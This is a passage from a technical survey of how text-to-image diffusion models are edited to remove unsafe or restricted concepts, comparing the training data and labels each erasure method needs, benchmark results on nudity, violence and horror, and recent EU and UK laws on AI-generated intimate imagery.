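where $x_t$ is the image with noise added, $w_t$ is a weight for step $t$, and sg means that training treats the first prediction as fixed. The model learns to predict for "a photo of a Grumpy Cat" what it already predicts for "a photo of a cat". The images enter only as the noisy inputs for the two predictions.

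A second version uses ordinary diffusion training with deliberately wrong captions, such as "Grumpy Cat" for a picture of a random cat. The first version converged faster and did less damage to related concepts. Both versions also keep training on the anchor images with their own prompts, because "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat" and the edit could otherwise make the model worse at generating ordinary cats. An edit takes about five minutes.

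One advantage of this approach for a content policy is that nobody has to handle unsafe pictures. An edit to remove nudity, for example, could train on generated pictures of clothed people. But the 16 removals that Kumari and colleagues tested covered particular characters and objects, artistic styles and memorised images. A category like horror would still lack a good anchor.

The memorised images needed an extra check because ChatGPT's anchor prompts often still led the model to reproduce the picture it had memorised from its training data. Kumari and colleagues therefore couldn't rely on the prompt alone to label an image. They kept the ten prompts that reproduced the picture least often, then used an image-similarity measure to detect and discard the remaining copies.

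### Generated images with masks

MACE (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses only eight images of each target concept. The user supplies a list of target phrases, and each phrase also needs a broader category or a generic stand-in, such as "sky" for "airplane".

MACE's first step uses only text. The text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt, so the vectors for the words around "airplane" also contain information about it. Lu and colleagues could still generate an image of a puppy after replacing the vector for "puppy" with the one for the end-of-text token. MACE therefore uses a formula much like UCE's to map the surrounding words to what they would have produced if the prompt had said "sky" instead. It uses captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, as the material to preserve.

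The images come in at the second step. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates eight pictures of the target, and Grounded-SAM, a segmentation model that outlines whatever a phrase names, marks where the target appears in each one. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{l}\lVert A^{i}_{t,l}\odot M\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $S$ is the set of tokens in the target phrase, $A^{i}_{t,l}$ is the attention map for token $i$ at layer $l$ and step $t$, and $M$ is the mask. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies the two location by location, so only attention inside the outline counts. The phrase gradually loses its influence over the region where the object used to appear.

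MACE needs eight images for each concept, and Grounded-SAM, rather than a person, labels them by drawing masks. Grounded-SAM can outline an airplane, but it is hard to say what it should outline for "humiliation", where the meaning comes from the whole scene. MACE would still need eight images for that concept, but the masks would probably be of little use as labels.

Forget-Me-Not also works on attention. It pushes the attention scores for the target concept towards zero and needs no replacement concept, according to *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods.

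### From forgetting sets to four photographs

Other methods come from machine unlearning and usually take a forgetting set as input, the training examples that a model should behave as if it had never seen. *SalUn* (2023) uses gradients to find the weights that matter most for forgetting and concentrates the changes there, in both image classifiers and generators. Computing those gradients requires examples of the target, so a name alone isn't enough, although a text-to-image model could in principle generate the examples itself.

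*Erasing Concepts from Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Few-shot Unlearning* cuts the forgetting set to four real photographs. It takes the ordinary diffusion loss and reverses the sign:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\tau(y^*))\rVert^2 .$$

Here $z_t$ is a noisy latent of one of the photographs, and $y^*$ is a stock caption such as "a photo of a" followed by the concept's name. Training changes only the text encoder $\tau$, so that the caption becomes less useful for denoising the photograph. The edit takes seven or eight seconds and needs no anchor.

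Kumari and colleagues had tried a reversed loss as a baseline and found that it damaged neighbouring concepts. The few-shot method limits the damage by stopping after four or five passes through the photographs, but the right stopping point varies between concepts. A classifier recognised no French horns after one pass, but it recognised 100% of golf balls after one pass, 45% after three and 15% after five. When the developers removed several concepts in turn, a fourth pass significantly degraded the other concepts. Four photographs are easy to find, but somebody also has to check the outputs to know when to stop.

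The number and source of the photographs also affected the result. With random noise in place of photographs, the Eiffel Tower stayed clearly recognisable. With two photographs, it was still present but harder to make out in some images. Four generated pictures removed it from some outputs and left others unclear. The prompt now led to generic buildings, whereas four real photographs had led to towers. The paper regards towers as the better result but accepts that this is a matter of judgement.

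None of these tests involved unsafe content. The paper also gives examples of failed edits for "church" and "parachute", which it attributes to how broad such concepts are in the text encoder. Yet in a separate test, its classifier recognised neither in 100 images of each, so a low detection rate can overstate how much of a concept has been removed. Violence is far broader than either concept, so four photographs are unlikely to represent it. For some categories, the law also limits which real examples anyone may collect.

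### Two hundred generated images in three minutes

Text-image collaborative erasure (TICoE) avoids collecting photographs by generating images of the target. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) use Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make up to 200 images per concept from a template such as "a photo of gun", which takes about three minutes on one graphics card. They add descriptive phrases where the plain prompt gives unrealistic images, and use a pretrained classifier to filter out poor samples.

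The method also uses GPT-5.0 to expand a keyword into a bank of related descriptions, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for "church". At each training step, it draws random non-negative weights $w_i$ that sum to one and mixes the encoded descriptions $e_i$ into a single vector, $e_c=\sum_i w_i e_i$. The mixture always lies between known descriptions of the concept, so training covers many wordings without drifting towards something unrelated.

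TICoE uses ESD's training target, with the mixed vector in place of the concept's name. Its latent starts from a generated picture of the target concept, whereas ESD's starts from pure noise. TICoE adds noise to the picture and combines it with features computed at several scales, which a small network learns alongside the edit.

Using pictures in this way can badly damage a model's ability to generate other objects. When Li and colleagues erased "gun" with Co-Erasing, an earlier image-guided method, the model produced recognisable cameras 39.68% of the time, down from 92.54%. They attribute this to features that reference pictures share with other objects, such as shape, pose and context. With TICoE, the figure was 92.06%. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack succeeded against TICoE in 2% of cases, compared with 20% for ESD and 36% for UCE, which are both text-only methods.

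The images account for only part of this robustness. The attack succeeded 38% of the time without the bank of descriptions and 16% of the time without multi-scale image processing, so text that GPT-5.0 wrote seems to account for much of the robustness. The images are also a small part of the work, since the whole edit took 52 minutes.

Li and colleagues say that their method relies on no external dataset. It uses no external images, but the classifier and GPT-5.0 were both trained on data that other people collected.

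### Pairs made by automatic editing

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, go a step further and give each picture of the target a counterpart from which an image editor has removed the concept. Let $z^{src}$ be the latent of the original and $z^{ref}$ that of the counterpart. Adding noise to the original gives $z_t^{src}=\alpha_t z^{src}+\sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the proportions of picture and noise. The method then computes the noise prediction that would make the model recover the counterpart:

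$$\epsilon_t^{redir}=\frac{z_t^{src}-\alpha_t z^{ref}}{\sigma_t} .$$

Substituting the first expression into the second shows what a pair contributes:

$$\epsilon_t^{redir}=\epsilon+\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,(z^{src}-z^{ref}) .$$

The target is the true noise plus a correction proportional to the difference between the two pictures. Suppose $\alpha_t=0.8$, $\sigma_t=0.6$ and the noise at some location is 0.5. If the location is in the background and both latents are 1.0, the correction is zero and the target is 0.5, as in ordinary training. If the editor has changed the value from 1.0 to 0.4, the correction is 0.8 and the target is 1.3. An unpaired picture doesn't separate the concept from its surroundings in this way.

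Training pulls two predictions towards this target, one made with the original's prompt and one with an empty prompt. The empty prompt matters because an edit tied to words may leave the model able to draw the concept in other ways. A further penalty keeps the model's predictions on the counterparts close to those of the frozen original model, so the counterparts also serve as a preserve list.

Making the pairs requires a different toolchain for each concept:

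- For Van Gogh's style, Stable Diffusion 1.5 redrew 100 source images as realistic pictures, ten times each. Edge and depth maps kept the layout in place.
- For Taylor Swift, a celebrity detector found the face, and the editor replaced it with an invented one in 50 pictures.
- For nudity, NudeNet located the exposed areas, and an inpainting model added clothing in 109 pictures.

In each case the team kept only the candidates that had lost the concept and preserved the rest of the picture.

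On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the most successful of seven attacks recovered the style in 0% of cases, the celebrity in 8% and nudity in 0.1%. One of the attacks, TINA+, uses no text. It recovered Van Gogh's style from the ESD model in 60% of cases and from the AdvUnlearn model in 68%, but never from VisualErase. Xiang and colleagues also developed TINA+, so an independent test would carry more weight. Still, the result suggests that editing with pairs of pictures can remove abilities that text-only edits leave behind.

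### Does self-made data remove supervision or move it?

Self-made data mostly moves the supervision into tools that other people have already trained. For each method, something has to determine what the pictures contain:

| Method | Supplied for each concept | What identifies the concept in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 1,000 generated images of the anchor | The anchor prompt |
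| MACE | 8 generated images of the target | The target prompt, with Grounded-SAM for its location |
| Few-shot Unlearning | 4 real images of the target | The person who chooses them |
| TICoE | Up to 200 generated images of the target | The target prompt, with a pretrained classifier as a filter |
| VisualErase, for nudity | 109 edited pairs | NudeNet, with a final selection of candidates |

Making matched pairs for nudity takes a developer almost no extra work, because NudeNet already exists. Gore would need a detector that locates wounds and an editor that can replace them with unbroken skin. For illegal activity, it isn't clear what the safe counterpart should look like, since a picture of a drug deal may show only two people and a small bag. A team working on such a category would have to train a detector or rely on a general vision-language model, and that step could require the labelling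 work that the method appeared to avoid.

Detectors also make mistakes. Xiang and colleagues found that NudeNet often flagged censored or non-explicit pictures, so they used a vision-language model to measure their results. They still used NudeNet to make the masks for their training pairs. False alarms probably matter less there, because adding clothing to a clothed person does little harm, but a body part the detector misses would stay in the "safe" half of a pair.

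Generated images also carry the generator's bias. TICoE makes its 200 images from the template "a photo of nudity". Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced almost only female bodies for the word "nudity", so these images are likely to have the same skew, and generating more of them would not correct it.

How well a prompt works as a label also depends on the generator. *InGuard* (2026), a report from a team at Alibaba, ran the same pornographic prompts through five recent open models and used a vision-language model to check the pictures. The checker flagged 76.92% of the pictures from HunyuanImage-2.1 but only 30.50% of those from FLUX.2-klein. A training set made with FLUX.2-klein and labelled by prompt alone would consist mostly of pictures that don't show the target content.

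### Safe-CLIP and the cost of assuming that generated means harmful

Retraining an encoder takes far more pairs, but the result can cover many categories at once. *Safe-CLIP* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP on ViSU, a synthetic dataset of safe and unsafe captions and images. According to *SafeR-CLIP* (2025), ViSU contains 169,000 quadruplets in 20 categories. The safe captions and photographs come from MS-COCO. A fine-tuned language model rewrote each caption into an unsafe version, and a diffusion model generated a matching image.

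The losses redirect unsafe content towards its safe counterpart while preserving the structure of the embedding space, where CLIP represents texts and images as vectors. For text, they train the encoder $T_\theta$ so that its embedding of an unsafe prompt, $T_\theta(p_u)$, approaches the frozen original encoder's embedding of the paired safe prompt, $T_0(p_s)$. A Stable Diffusion model that uses the new encoder then receives an embedding close to that of the safe prompt.

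Safe-CLIP releases only the text of its ViSU dataset, and only to verified researchers. It withholds the unsafe images but publishes the random seeds and instructions for regenerating them. A team adding a category can therefore start from the existing captions but has to produce all the unsafe images itself.

Nobody checked each generated item before treating it as unsafe. In Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, an overlapping team examined that assumption. A caption about fraud may lead to a picture of an ordinary office, while a harmless caption about an operating theatre may lead to a disturbing picture of surgery. For a new dataset, ViSUv2, they labelled the generated caption and the generated image separately:

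| Generated caption | Generated image | Share of generated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 52.3% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 30.5% |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8.4% |
| Safe | Safe | 8.8% |

Only the first row fits the assumption that generated pairs are harmful. The other three rows add up to 47.7%, so nearly half the pairs would give wrong supervision under that assumption. Images are the larger problem, since more than a third of the unsafe captions led to a safe image. This is further evidence against labelling an image by its prompt, and it matters for every method that generates its own images.

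The labels behind this figure also came largely from models. The language model LLaMA-3.1-8B rewrote the captions and also classified them as safe or unsafe, so its weaknesses could affect both steps, though people checked the labels, which reduces that risk. The figure is also for ViSUv2, which uses newer generators and different concepts, so the figure for the original ViSU could be higher or lower.

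ShieldCLIP's training objective treats the four cases differently. It preserves the meaning of real and safe generated content by keeping it close to the frozen CLIP's representations, and it moves unsafe content towards its real, safe counterpart. In mixed pairs, it updates only the unsafe half. When both halves are unsafe, an additional term keeps the caption and image consistent as they move. Poppi and colleagues report that ShieldCLIP produces fewer harmful outputs than Safe-CLIP with both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL. In their ablation tests, both the separate labels and the new objective contributed to the improvement.

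The ViSUv2 team also relied heavily on models to define its categories. The dataset has 195,000 quadruplets and takes its 578 harmful concepts from CoPro, which Liu and colleagues made for Latent Guard. To find what the 20 older categories missed, the team grouped the concepts into 30 clusters, picked the eight furthest from the existing categories, and named them with ChatGPT's help. One of the new categories is "mental health issues", which few content policies would ban outright, so a company that adopts the dataset also adopts someone else's idea of what is harmful.

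### What another 8,931 pairs bought

Text pairs alone take less work to collect. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, train a text encoder using only pairs of unsafe and safe prompts, without images. They added 8,931 prompt pairs to extend their method from nudity to violence and illegal content, which is far less data than ViSU contains but far more than one word per category. The additional pairs are necessary because examples that turn a nude person into a clothed one don't show the encoder what should replace a robbery.

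The same paper shows that pairs say little about what to preserve. Most methods of this kind protect harmless prompts $p_1,\dots,p_B$ one at a time, by minimising

$$1-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\cos\big(T_\theta(p_i),\,T_0(p_i)\big) .$$

This keeps each prompt near its original position but doesn't protect the relations between prompts. "Three dogs" and "two dogs" can each move only slightly and still become harder to tell apart.

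DES, an earlier method that also retrains the text encoder, makes the model follow ordinary prompts less accurately. Its score on TIFA, which checks whether a picture has the right objects, colours, numbers and relations, is 71.6, compared with 76.3 for the unedited model, and accuracy on food prompts drops by 13%. FID does not show this loss, as DES scores 16.23, slightly better than the unedited model's 17.23. Yousaf and colleagues add penalties to DES for shrinking the overall spread of the embeddings and for changing the similarity between neighbouring prompts. With these penalties, the TIFA score rises to 75.4 and attacks succeed 1.2% of the time on average. The penalties need only harmless prompts, so they add little labelling. The food result suggests, though, that a team should check ordinary subjects far from the banned category before trusting a set of pairs.

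### Guardrails that leave the generator frozen

Some systems train classifiers on the generator's internal representations without changing its weights. They aren't erasure methods in the narrow sense, but they still require labels.

In *SafeGuider*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that the vector for the end-of-text token captures the meaning of the whole prompt. They use a three-layer network to classify that vector as safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, a search changes the prompt's tokens until the classifier accepts the result, keeping it as close as possible to the original request, so the user gets a harmless picture instead of a refusal.

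SafeGuider covers seven categories, from pornography to illegal activities, and attacks against it succeeded at most 5.48% of the time. It removed 86.61% to 93.32% of sexual content on the kinds of attack it had trained on, and 81.71% to 88.52% on unfamiliar kinds. The classifier determines when to intervene and also guides the search for a replacement, so a gap in its labelled prompts affects both steps.

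InGuard requires more detailed labels. Its prompt classifier sorts requests into unsafe, risky and benign. The system blocks unsafe requests, adjusts the encoded text of risky ones and lets benign ones through. Partway through denoising, a second classifier checks a rough estimate of the finished picture and stops the process if it detects a problem.

To get realistic prompts, the Alibaba team had a vision-language model describe internet images in English and Chinese. The prompts have severity grades for pornography and gore, and separate labels for five protected characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob. The team also included harmless prompts that are close to the banned content, such as "a round blue robot animal without ears", which resembles Doraemon but isn't him. These serve as a preserve list because they show what is still allowed.

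*InGuard* reports that between 97.9% and 98.8% of outcomes were safe across five recent open models. This is some of the best evidence that trained guardrails work on current generators, but it covers only pornography, gore and five characters. Adding a sixth character would presumably require new labelled prompts, and a generator with a different latent space its own latent detector.

### Dividing the training data in advance

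Pristine Models need the most supervision, because someone has to sort the training data before the generator exists. Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Pristine Models*, start with a list of restricted concepts and divide the captioned images into a set $D_{safe}$ that contains none of them and a set $D_{unsafe}$ in which every image contains at least one. The network's attention layers have safe, unsafe and shared branches, with parameters $\phi$, and training minimises

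$$\mathcal{L}_{gen}(\{\phi_{shared},\phi_{safe}\};D_{safe})+\mathcal{L}_{gen}(\{\phi_{shared},\phi_{unsafe}\};D_{unsafe}) ,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{gen}$ is the usual loss for training a generator. A language model splits each caption to match. "A dark assault rifle resting on sand" becomes "an assault rifle" for the unsafe branch and "a dark object resting on sand" for the shared one. The shared branch can then learn about lighting and sand from a picture of a rifle. After training, the developer detaches the unsafe branch.

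The main experiment used ImageNet, about a million photographs that already have class labels. Sundara Rajan and colleagues treated 131 dog-related classes as safe and the other 869 as unsafe. In a version built on Stable Diffusion's U-Net, a classifier recognised the unsafe classes in 67% of pictures from a model trained on everything, and in 0% once the unsafe branch was removed. Accuracy on the safe classes was 81%, compared with 82% for the model trained on everything and 80% for one trained only on safe data.

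Garbage trucks and ladybugs are convenient stand-ins for unsafe content because ImageNet's labels already separate them from dogs. Real unsafe categories have less clear boundaries, and an unsafe image mislabelled as safe would train the branches that remain. Sundara Rajan and colleagues also trained a version on CC12M, a larger web collection, which needs only a list of restricted concepts and not a main subject for every image. The list must still be complete before training starts. To restrict concepts added later, they edit the finished model.

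## Does more labelled data remove unsafe content better?

In a benchmark that Chen and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, more training images helped two of four image-based methods remove far more unsafe content but barely changed the results of the other two. The two that improved also did more damage to ordinary images. The method that removed the most unsafe images needed only a list of words. All the training images came from a generator, so the experiment doesn't show whether more labelling by people would help.

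### The benchmark

The team tested 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using four sets of prompts:

| Prompt set | Where the prompts come from | Prompts | Images per prompt | Images that annotators judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | An online gallery of generated art, searched with 26 unsafe keywords | 4,703 | 1 | 41.02% |
| 4chan | Posts on an anonymous image board | 500 | 3 | 23.13% |
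| Lexica | The same gallery, searched with 34 keywords from DALL·E's content policy | 404 | 3 | 54.37% |
| Template | 30 phrases inserted into a fixed sentence | 30 | 20 | 75.83% |

The annotators found horror in 21.51% of the 8,015 images that the unedited model made from these prompts, nudity in 16.04% and violence in 10.97%. The 4chan prompts had the most offensive wording, with toxicity scores above 0.8 out of 1, but led to the smallest share of unsafe images. Chen and colleagues suggest that many of these posts express opinions and describe little that a model could draw.

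Of the 14 shared keywords, four are for nudity, five for violence and five for horror. The image-based methods use 600 generated pictures, 200 per theme. The team didn't tune any method's published settings for a particular theme.

The main score is the erasure proportion,

$$EP=\frac{N_{origin}-N}{N_{origin}} ,$$

where $N_{origin}$ is the number of images that a detector flags before the edit and $N$ is the number it flags afterwards. On the Template prompts, the published percentages all fit a starting count of 412 flagged images. SLD-Max, the strongest preset of SLD, leaves 32, so its erasure proportion is $(412-32)/412 = 380/412$, or 92.23%. A negative value means that the edited model produced more flagged images than the original.

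### Words against images

The table combines the results for all three themes and all four prompt sets. It also gives FID on 10,000 ordinary captions, where lower is better. Negative prompts, a standard feature of Stable Diffusion, steer each image away from a list of words. SelfD uses safe images to learn a vector for the opposite of the target concept.

| Method | Supervision in the benchmark | Erasure proportion | FID |
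|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | Words, at run time | 91.81% | 33.43 |
| SLD-Strong | Words, at run time | 80.22% | 27.72 |
| Negative prompts | Words, at run time | 71.65% | 26.32 |
| AdvUnlearn | Words, with training | 70.58% | 22.24 |
| SalUn | Safe and unsafe images | 64.00% | 24.70 |
| SLD-Medium | Words, at run time | 58.43% | 24.02 |
| SelfD | Safe images | 55.50% | 30.01 |
| MACE | Unsafe images | 33.51% | 51.24 |
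| Concept Ablation | Safe images | 28.99% | 19.26 |
| UCE | Words, by formula | 26.09% | 33.67 |
| ESD-x | Words, with training | 7.88% | 18.64 |
| SPM | Words, with training | 5.54% | 19.40 |
| ESD-u | Words, with training | 5.44% | 17.77 |

Text-only methods take both the top four places and the bottom four, so the type of supervision is a poor guide to the result. But among methods that change the model's weights, every image-based method beat every text-only one except AdvUnlearn. This is some evidence that images help when editing weights. AdvUnlearn makes up for the lack of images with more computation. It takes about ten hours to erase one concept, compared with eight minutes for SalUn and one minute for MACE, according to training times listed by Chen and colleagues.

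Methods that removed more unsafe content usually lost some image quality. SLD-Max had one of the worst FID scores, and the four methods with the best scores removed less than 30% of unsafe images. MACE did badly on both removal and quality. Its score for matching images to ordinary captions was 16.39, while AdvUnlearn scored 23.20, SLD-Max 23.75 and ESD-x 25.11. SPM scored best on this measure but removed almost no unsafe content.

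ESD-u's overall score of 5.44% understates how useful it would be to a developer who only needs to remove nudity. When used with the same settings to erase nudity alone, ESD-u removed between 61.97% and 85.22% of the flagged images, depending on the prompts and the word list. It did much worse on violence and horror alone.

Filtering the original training data requires the most labels, but it barely reduced unsafe content in Stable Diffusion. Version 2.1, which was retrained on classifier-filtered images, produced only 2.16% fewer unsafe images than version 1.4, and 3.94% fewer images containing nudity. Version 2.1 also has a different text encoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, but it shows that a model can still produce unsafe content after extensive automatic labelling.

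SLD-Max and AdvUnlearn held up best against prompts designed to defeat the edits, although anyone with a copy of the model can switch SLD off.

### Twenty, 200 or 1,000 images

Comparing different methods can't isolate the effect of data, because the methods differ in so many other ways. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained each image-based method on 20, 200 and 1,000 generated pictures per theme. The table shows the erasure proportions on I2P, the largest prompt set, in that order:

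| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 48%, 47%, 48% | 78%, 79%, 79% | 26%, 27%, 26% |
| MACE | 65%, 65%, 65% | 60%, 57%, 64% | −15%, −14%, −15% |
| SelfD | 18%, 73%, 84% | 26%, 61%, 66% | 12%, 36%, 53% |
| SalUn | 25%, 81%, 97% | 30%, 76%, 95% | 4%, 36%, 46% |

Concept Ablation and MACE did about as well with 20 images as with 1,000. This is unsurprising for MACE, which its developers designed to work with eight. SelfD and SalUn improved most between 20 and 200 images. Chen and colleagues explain that the new layers SelfD adds to the U-Net need plenty of data. SalUn uses unsafe images to find the weights to change, so a larger set lets it find and change them more thoroughly.

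For SalUn and SelfD, the gains came with worse ordinary images, as measured by FID (lower is better). Going from 20 to 1,000 pictures of nudity raised SalUn's FID from 17.85 to 23.68 and SelfD's from 18.57 to 31.62, while Concept Ablation's stayed at 18.9. The worst case was horror, where SalUn with 1,000 pictures still removed less than half of the flagged images on I2P, but its FID had risen from 18.94 to 46.57. A team that increases the data for these methods should therefore measure the quality of ordinary images again each time.

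Training length could also explain part of the pattern. The published settings list 50 training steps for MACE and 200 for Concept Ablation, with no separate values for the larger sets. If each step used one picture, neither method would have used all 1,000. The settings also list 20 steps for SelfD, which may mean 20 passes through the data. If so, more pictures would also have meant more training. Chen and colleagues report no error bars, so small differences such as MACE's on violence may be noise.

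### Longer word lists

Longer word lists didn't reliably help the text-only methods. The team compared the full lists with shorter ones: "nudity" alone, "violence" with "blood", and "horror" with "human flesh". They describe the results as comparable, but for some methods the results differed substantially. On I2P, the longer list raised UCE's score for violence from 40.92% to 65.42% but lowered its score for horror from 11.13% to 5.07%. For AdvUnlearn on the 4chan prompts, the longer horror list lowered the score from 30.77% to 13.56%.

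Choosing the right keyword can matter more than adding another. To decide on the short lists, the team tested one keyword at a time as a negative prompt. For prompts about "seductive", the keyword "nudity" removed all the flagged images, while "seductive" itself removed only 47.37%. For prompts about "horror", "human flesh" removed all the flagged images, while "horror" removed 55.56%. For prompts about "human flesh", "horror" removed just 5.26%. The percentages appear to be based on about 20 images each, so the exact values are uncertain, but the gaps are large and would be hard to predict from the words' meanings.

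### Horror and the detector that measured it

Horror was the hardest theme for almost every method that changes weights. With the full word list, AdvUnlearn removed 44.65% of flagged horror images on I2P, and ESD-u removed only 2.04%. The run-time methods did better. Negative prompts removed 74.21%, and SLD-Max removed 90.04%. Chen and colleagues say horror is harder to remove because it depends on mood, atmosphere and symbols, whereas nudity and violence usually involve something concrete, such as a body part or blood.

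MACE's negative scores partly fit that explanation, since a frightening scene may contain nothing for its masks to outline. But that can't explain why flagged images became more common after the edit. The damaged model may have drawn more malformed faces. The detector that scored the results looks for the benchmark's own keywords, which include "distorted face" and "disturbing", so it might well count these as horror. The team didn't test this.

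The scores also depend on how well the detector agrees with people. Chen and colleagues compared several detectors with the annotators' labels before choosing one. For horror they report:

| Detector | What it needs for a new category | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual question answering (VQA) | A written description | 89.25% | 94.75% | 83.75% |
| CLIP | A written description | 74.57% | 48.17% | 52.56% |
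| MHSC | Training on labelled images | 73.61% | 16.04% | 26.23% |

Recall is the share of images labelled as horror by the annotators that the detector also flagged. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged images that really showed horror. Accuracy alone can be misleading. On violence, CLIP was 90.72% accurate but found only 34.95% of the violent images. About 11% of all the images were violent, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been about 89% accurate.

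MHSC is the only one of the three that learned each theme from labelled images, and it missed most of the horror. Whoever labelled its training images may have defined horror differently, so this doesn't show that labels are useless. The team notes that MHSC is conservative and VQA more sensitive. The result suggests that labels made under one policy can be a poor fit for another, whereas a user can adjust VQA by rewriting a question.

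VQA's F1 and recall imply that about a quarter of the images it flagged as horror weren't horror to the annotators. That share seems to have been larger in the main experiments. On the 4chan prompts, all the erasure proportions for horror fit a starting count of 494 flagged images out of 1,500, but the annotators had found horror in only 4.87%, or 73. If those figures are right, most of the flagged images were not horror to people, so the horror scores on these prompts are weak evidence of how well the edits worked.

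### Over-removal

If a policy bans nudity but allows swimwear, an edit should leave bellies and feet intact. To test this, Chen and colleagues used NudeNet to measure what proportion of breasts, genitals and buttocks an edit erased, and what proportion of other parts, such as feet, armpits and bellies. They then subtracted the second proportion from the first. A high result means that the edit erases a much larger share of the parts a nudity policy bans than of the others.

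SLD-Medium scored 12.03 percentage points, AdvUnlearn 10.10 and Concept Ablation 8.14. SalUn scored lowest, at −6.38, which means it removed ordinary body parts at a higher rate than explicit ones. The team attributes this to SalUn learning what nudity looks like from unsafe images and ending up associating the whole human body with it.

Unsafe images don't always have this effect, though. MACE also trains on them and scored 3.46, perhaps because its masks limit where the edit applies. The problem also occurs in a text-only method, ESD-u, which scored −0.30. SLD became less precise at stronger settings, and its score fell to 3.81 at the maximum preset.

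### Keyword images and human labels

Chen and colleagues conclude that blindly adding training data has limited benefits for most methods. When data is scarce, they recommend methods that need only keywords. The results for nudity and violence support this advice, since SLD-Max, which uses no pictures, removed more than 90% of both on every prompt set.

The results are much weaker evidence about data that people collect and label, because the larger training sets contained more generated pictures for the same keywords. For nudity, with four keywords, a set of 20 has five pictures per keyword and a set of 1,000 has 250. The extra 245 come from the same generator, with any biases it has. People who label real images can add things that the keywords miss, such as male nudity or an injury in ordinary daylight. They can also label borderline pictures as acceptable. The benchmark does not measure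 the value of that work, which would require training the same method on equal numbers of keyword-generated and human-labelled images.

The scoring would also have hidden part of any benefit from more labelled data. The detector's questions come from the same 14 keywords that defined the target, so removing content that a policy forbids but the keywords omit doesn't improve an edit's score. Independent human labels on the edited images would avoid this, but the annotators labelled only images from the unedited model.

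Keeping the published settings made the comparison consistent but probably unfair to some methods. Most of the original papers had tested only nudity removal, so their settings may not suit violence or horror. Using a few labelled images per theme to choose a learning rate or stopping point might improve a text-only method more than another thousand training images would improve SalUn. The benchmark didn't test this use of labels.

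The choice of themes also favours keywords. Chen and colleagues left out hate and extremist content because its meaning depends heavily on context and it often has no distinctive look. They also found that a prompt about discrimination might produce a picture of a person with nothing discriminatory in it. A generator can't supply useful training pictures for such categories, so human labels would probably help most there.

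## What has to be redone when a content policy changes?

What has to be redone depends on the kind of change and on whether the old rule is stored in a list of words, in labels on pictures, or in the generator's weights. A policy change can add a category of banned content, drop one, move the boundary of one, or make an exception that depends on context. Tests of concept editing mostly cover additions. These are often the easiest changes to make, because an edit can remove something that it can't put back, and because exceptions often depend on facts that a picture doesn't show.

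### Recent changes in law and policy

The EU added a category when it banned AI-generated intimate imagery. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the AI Act to prohibit systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions started to apply on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) puts the maximum fine for a company at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

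Lawmakers added the category quickly. It wasn't in the European Commission's proposal of November 2025, and the Council, which represents member states' governments, introduced it in March 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026), a little over four months before the ban applied. The digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the prohibitions and bypassed the AI Act's own procedure for adding them. The Commission's guidelines on the bans were still a draft in December, open for comment until 8 January 2027. A team that wrote its labelling instructions for the first day of the ban may therefore have to revise them within months.

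A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant to produce such material. It also breaks the rule if the system lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that needs no significant technical modification. The regulation's introduction lists data cleaning, refusal training and output filters among its examples of safeguards. It doesn't mention editing a model's weights, but safeguards outside the list can also count. Safeguards must "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such output, so a provider needs test results even if the edit needed only a word as input.

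The ban also contains exceptions that depend on context. The same image can be lawful or unlawful depending on consent, which isn't visible in the picture. Editing an existing nude photograph falls under the ban if the edit exposes more of the body, but not if it changes only the background. Labelling data for that rule requires comparing the picture before and after the edit. Removing nudity altogether would avoid these distinctions but also remove artistic nudes and medical images that the law allows.

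Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026) reports that on 6 February 2026 the UK made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone to create one. Previously, only sharing such an image was illegal. The law doesn't change what these images look like, so a detector needs no new visual labels, but a service can no longer treat private generation as harmless.

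On 6 November 2026, the UK also made some previously legal pornography illegal to possess or publish. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) lists images of strangulation, suffocation, sex between relatives and sex involving anyone under 16. The last two categories include role-play by adults. According to Legal 500's *New Pornography Laws* (2026), the people in the picture must appear real to a reasonable person. Strangulation is a visible act that an edit could target by name. But two adults pretending to be siblings may look like any other couple, so a detector would probably need the prompt or caption as well as the image.

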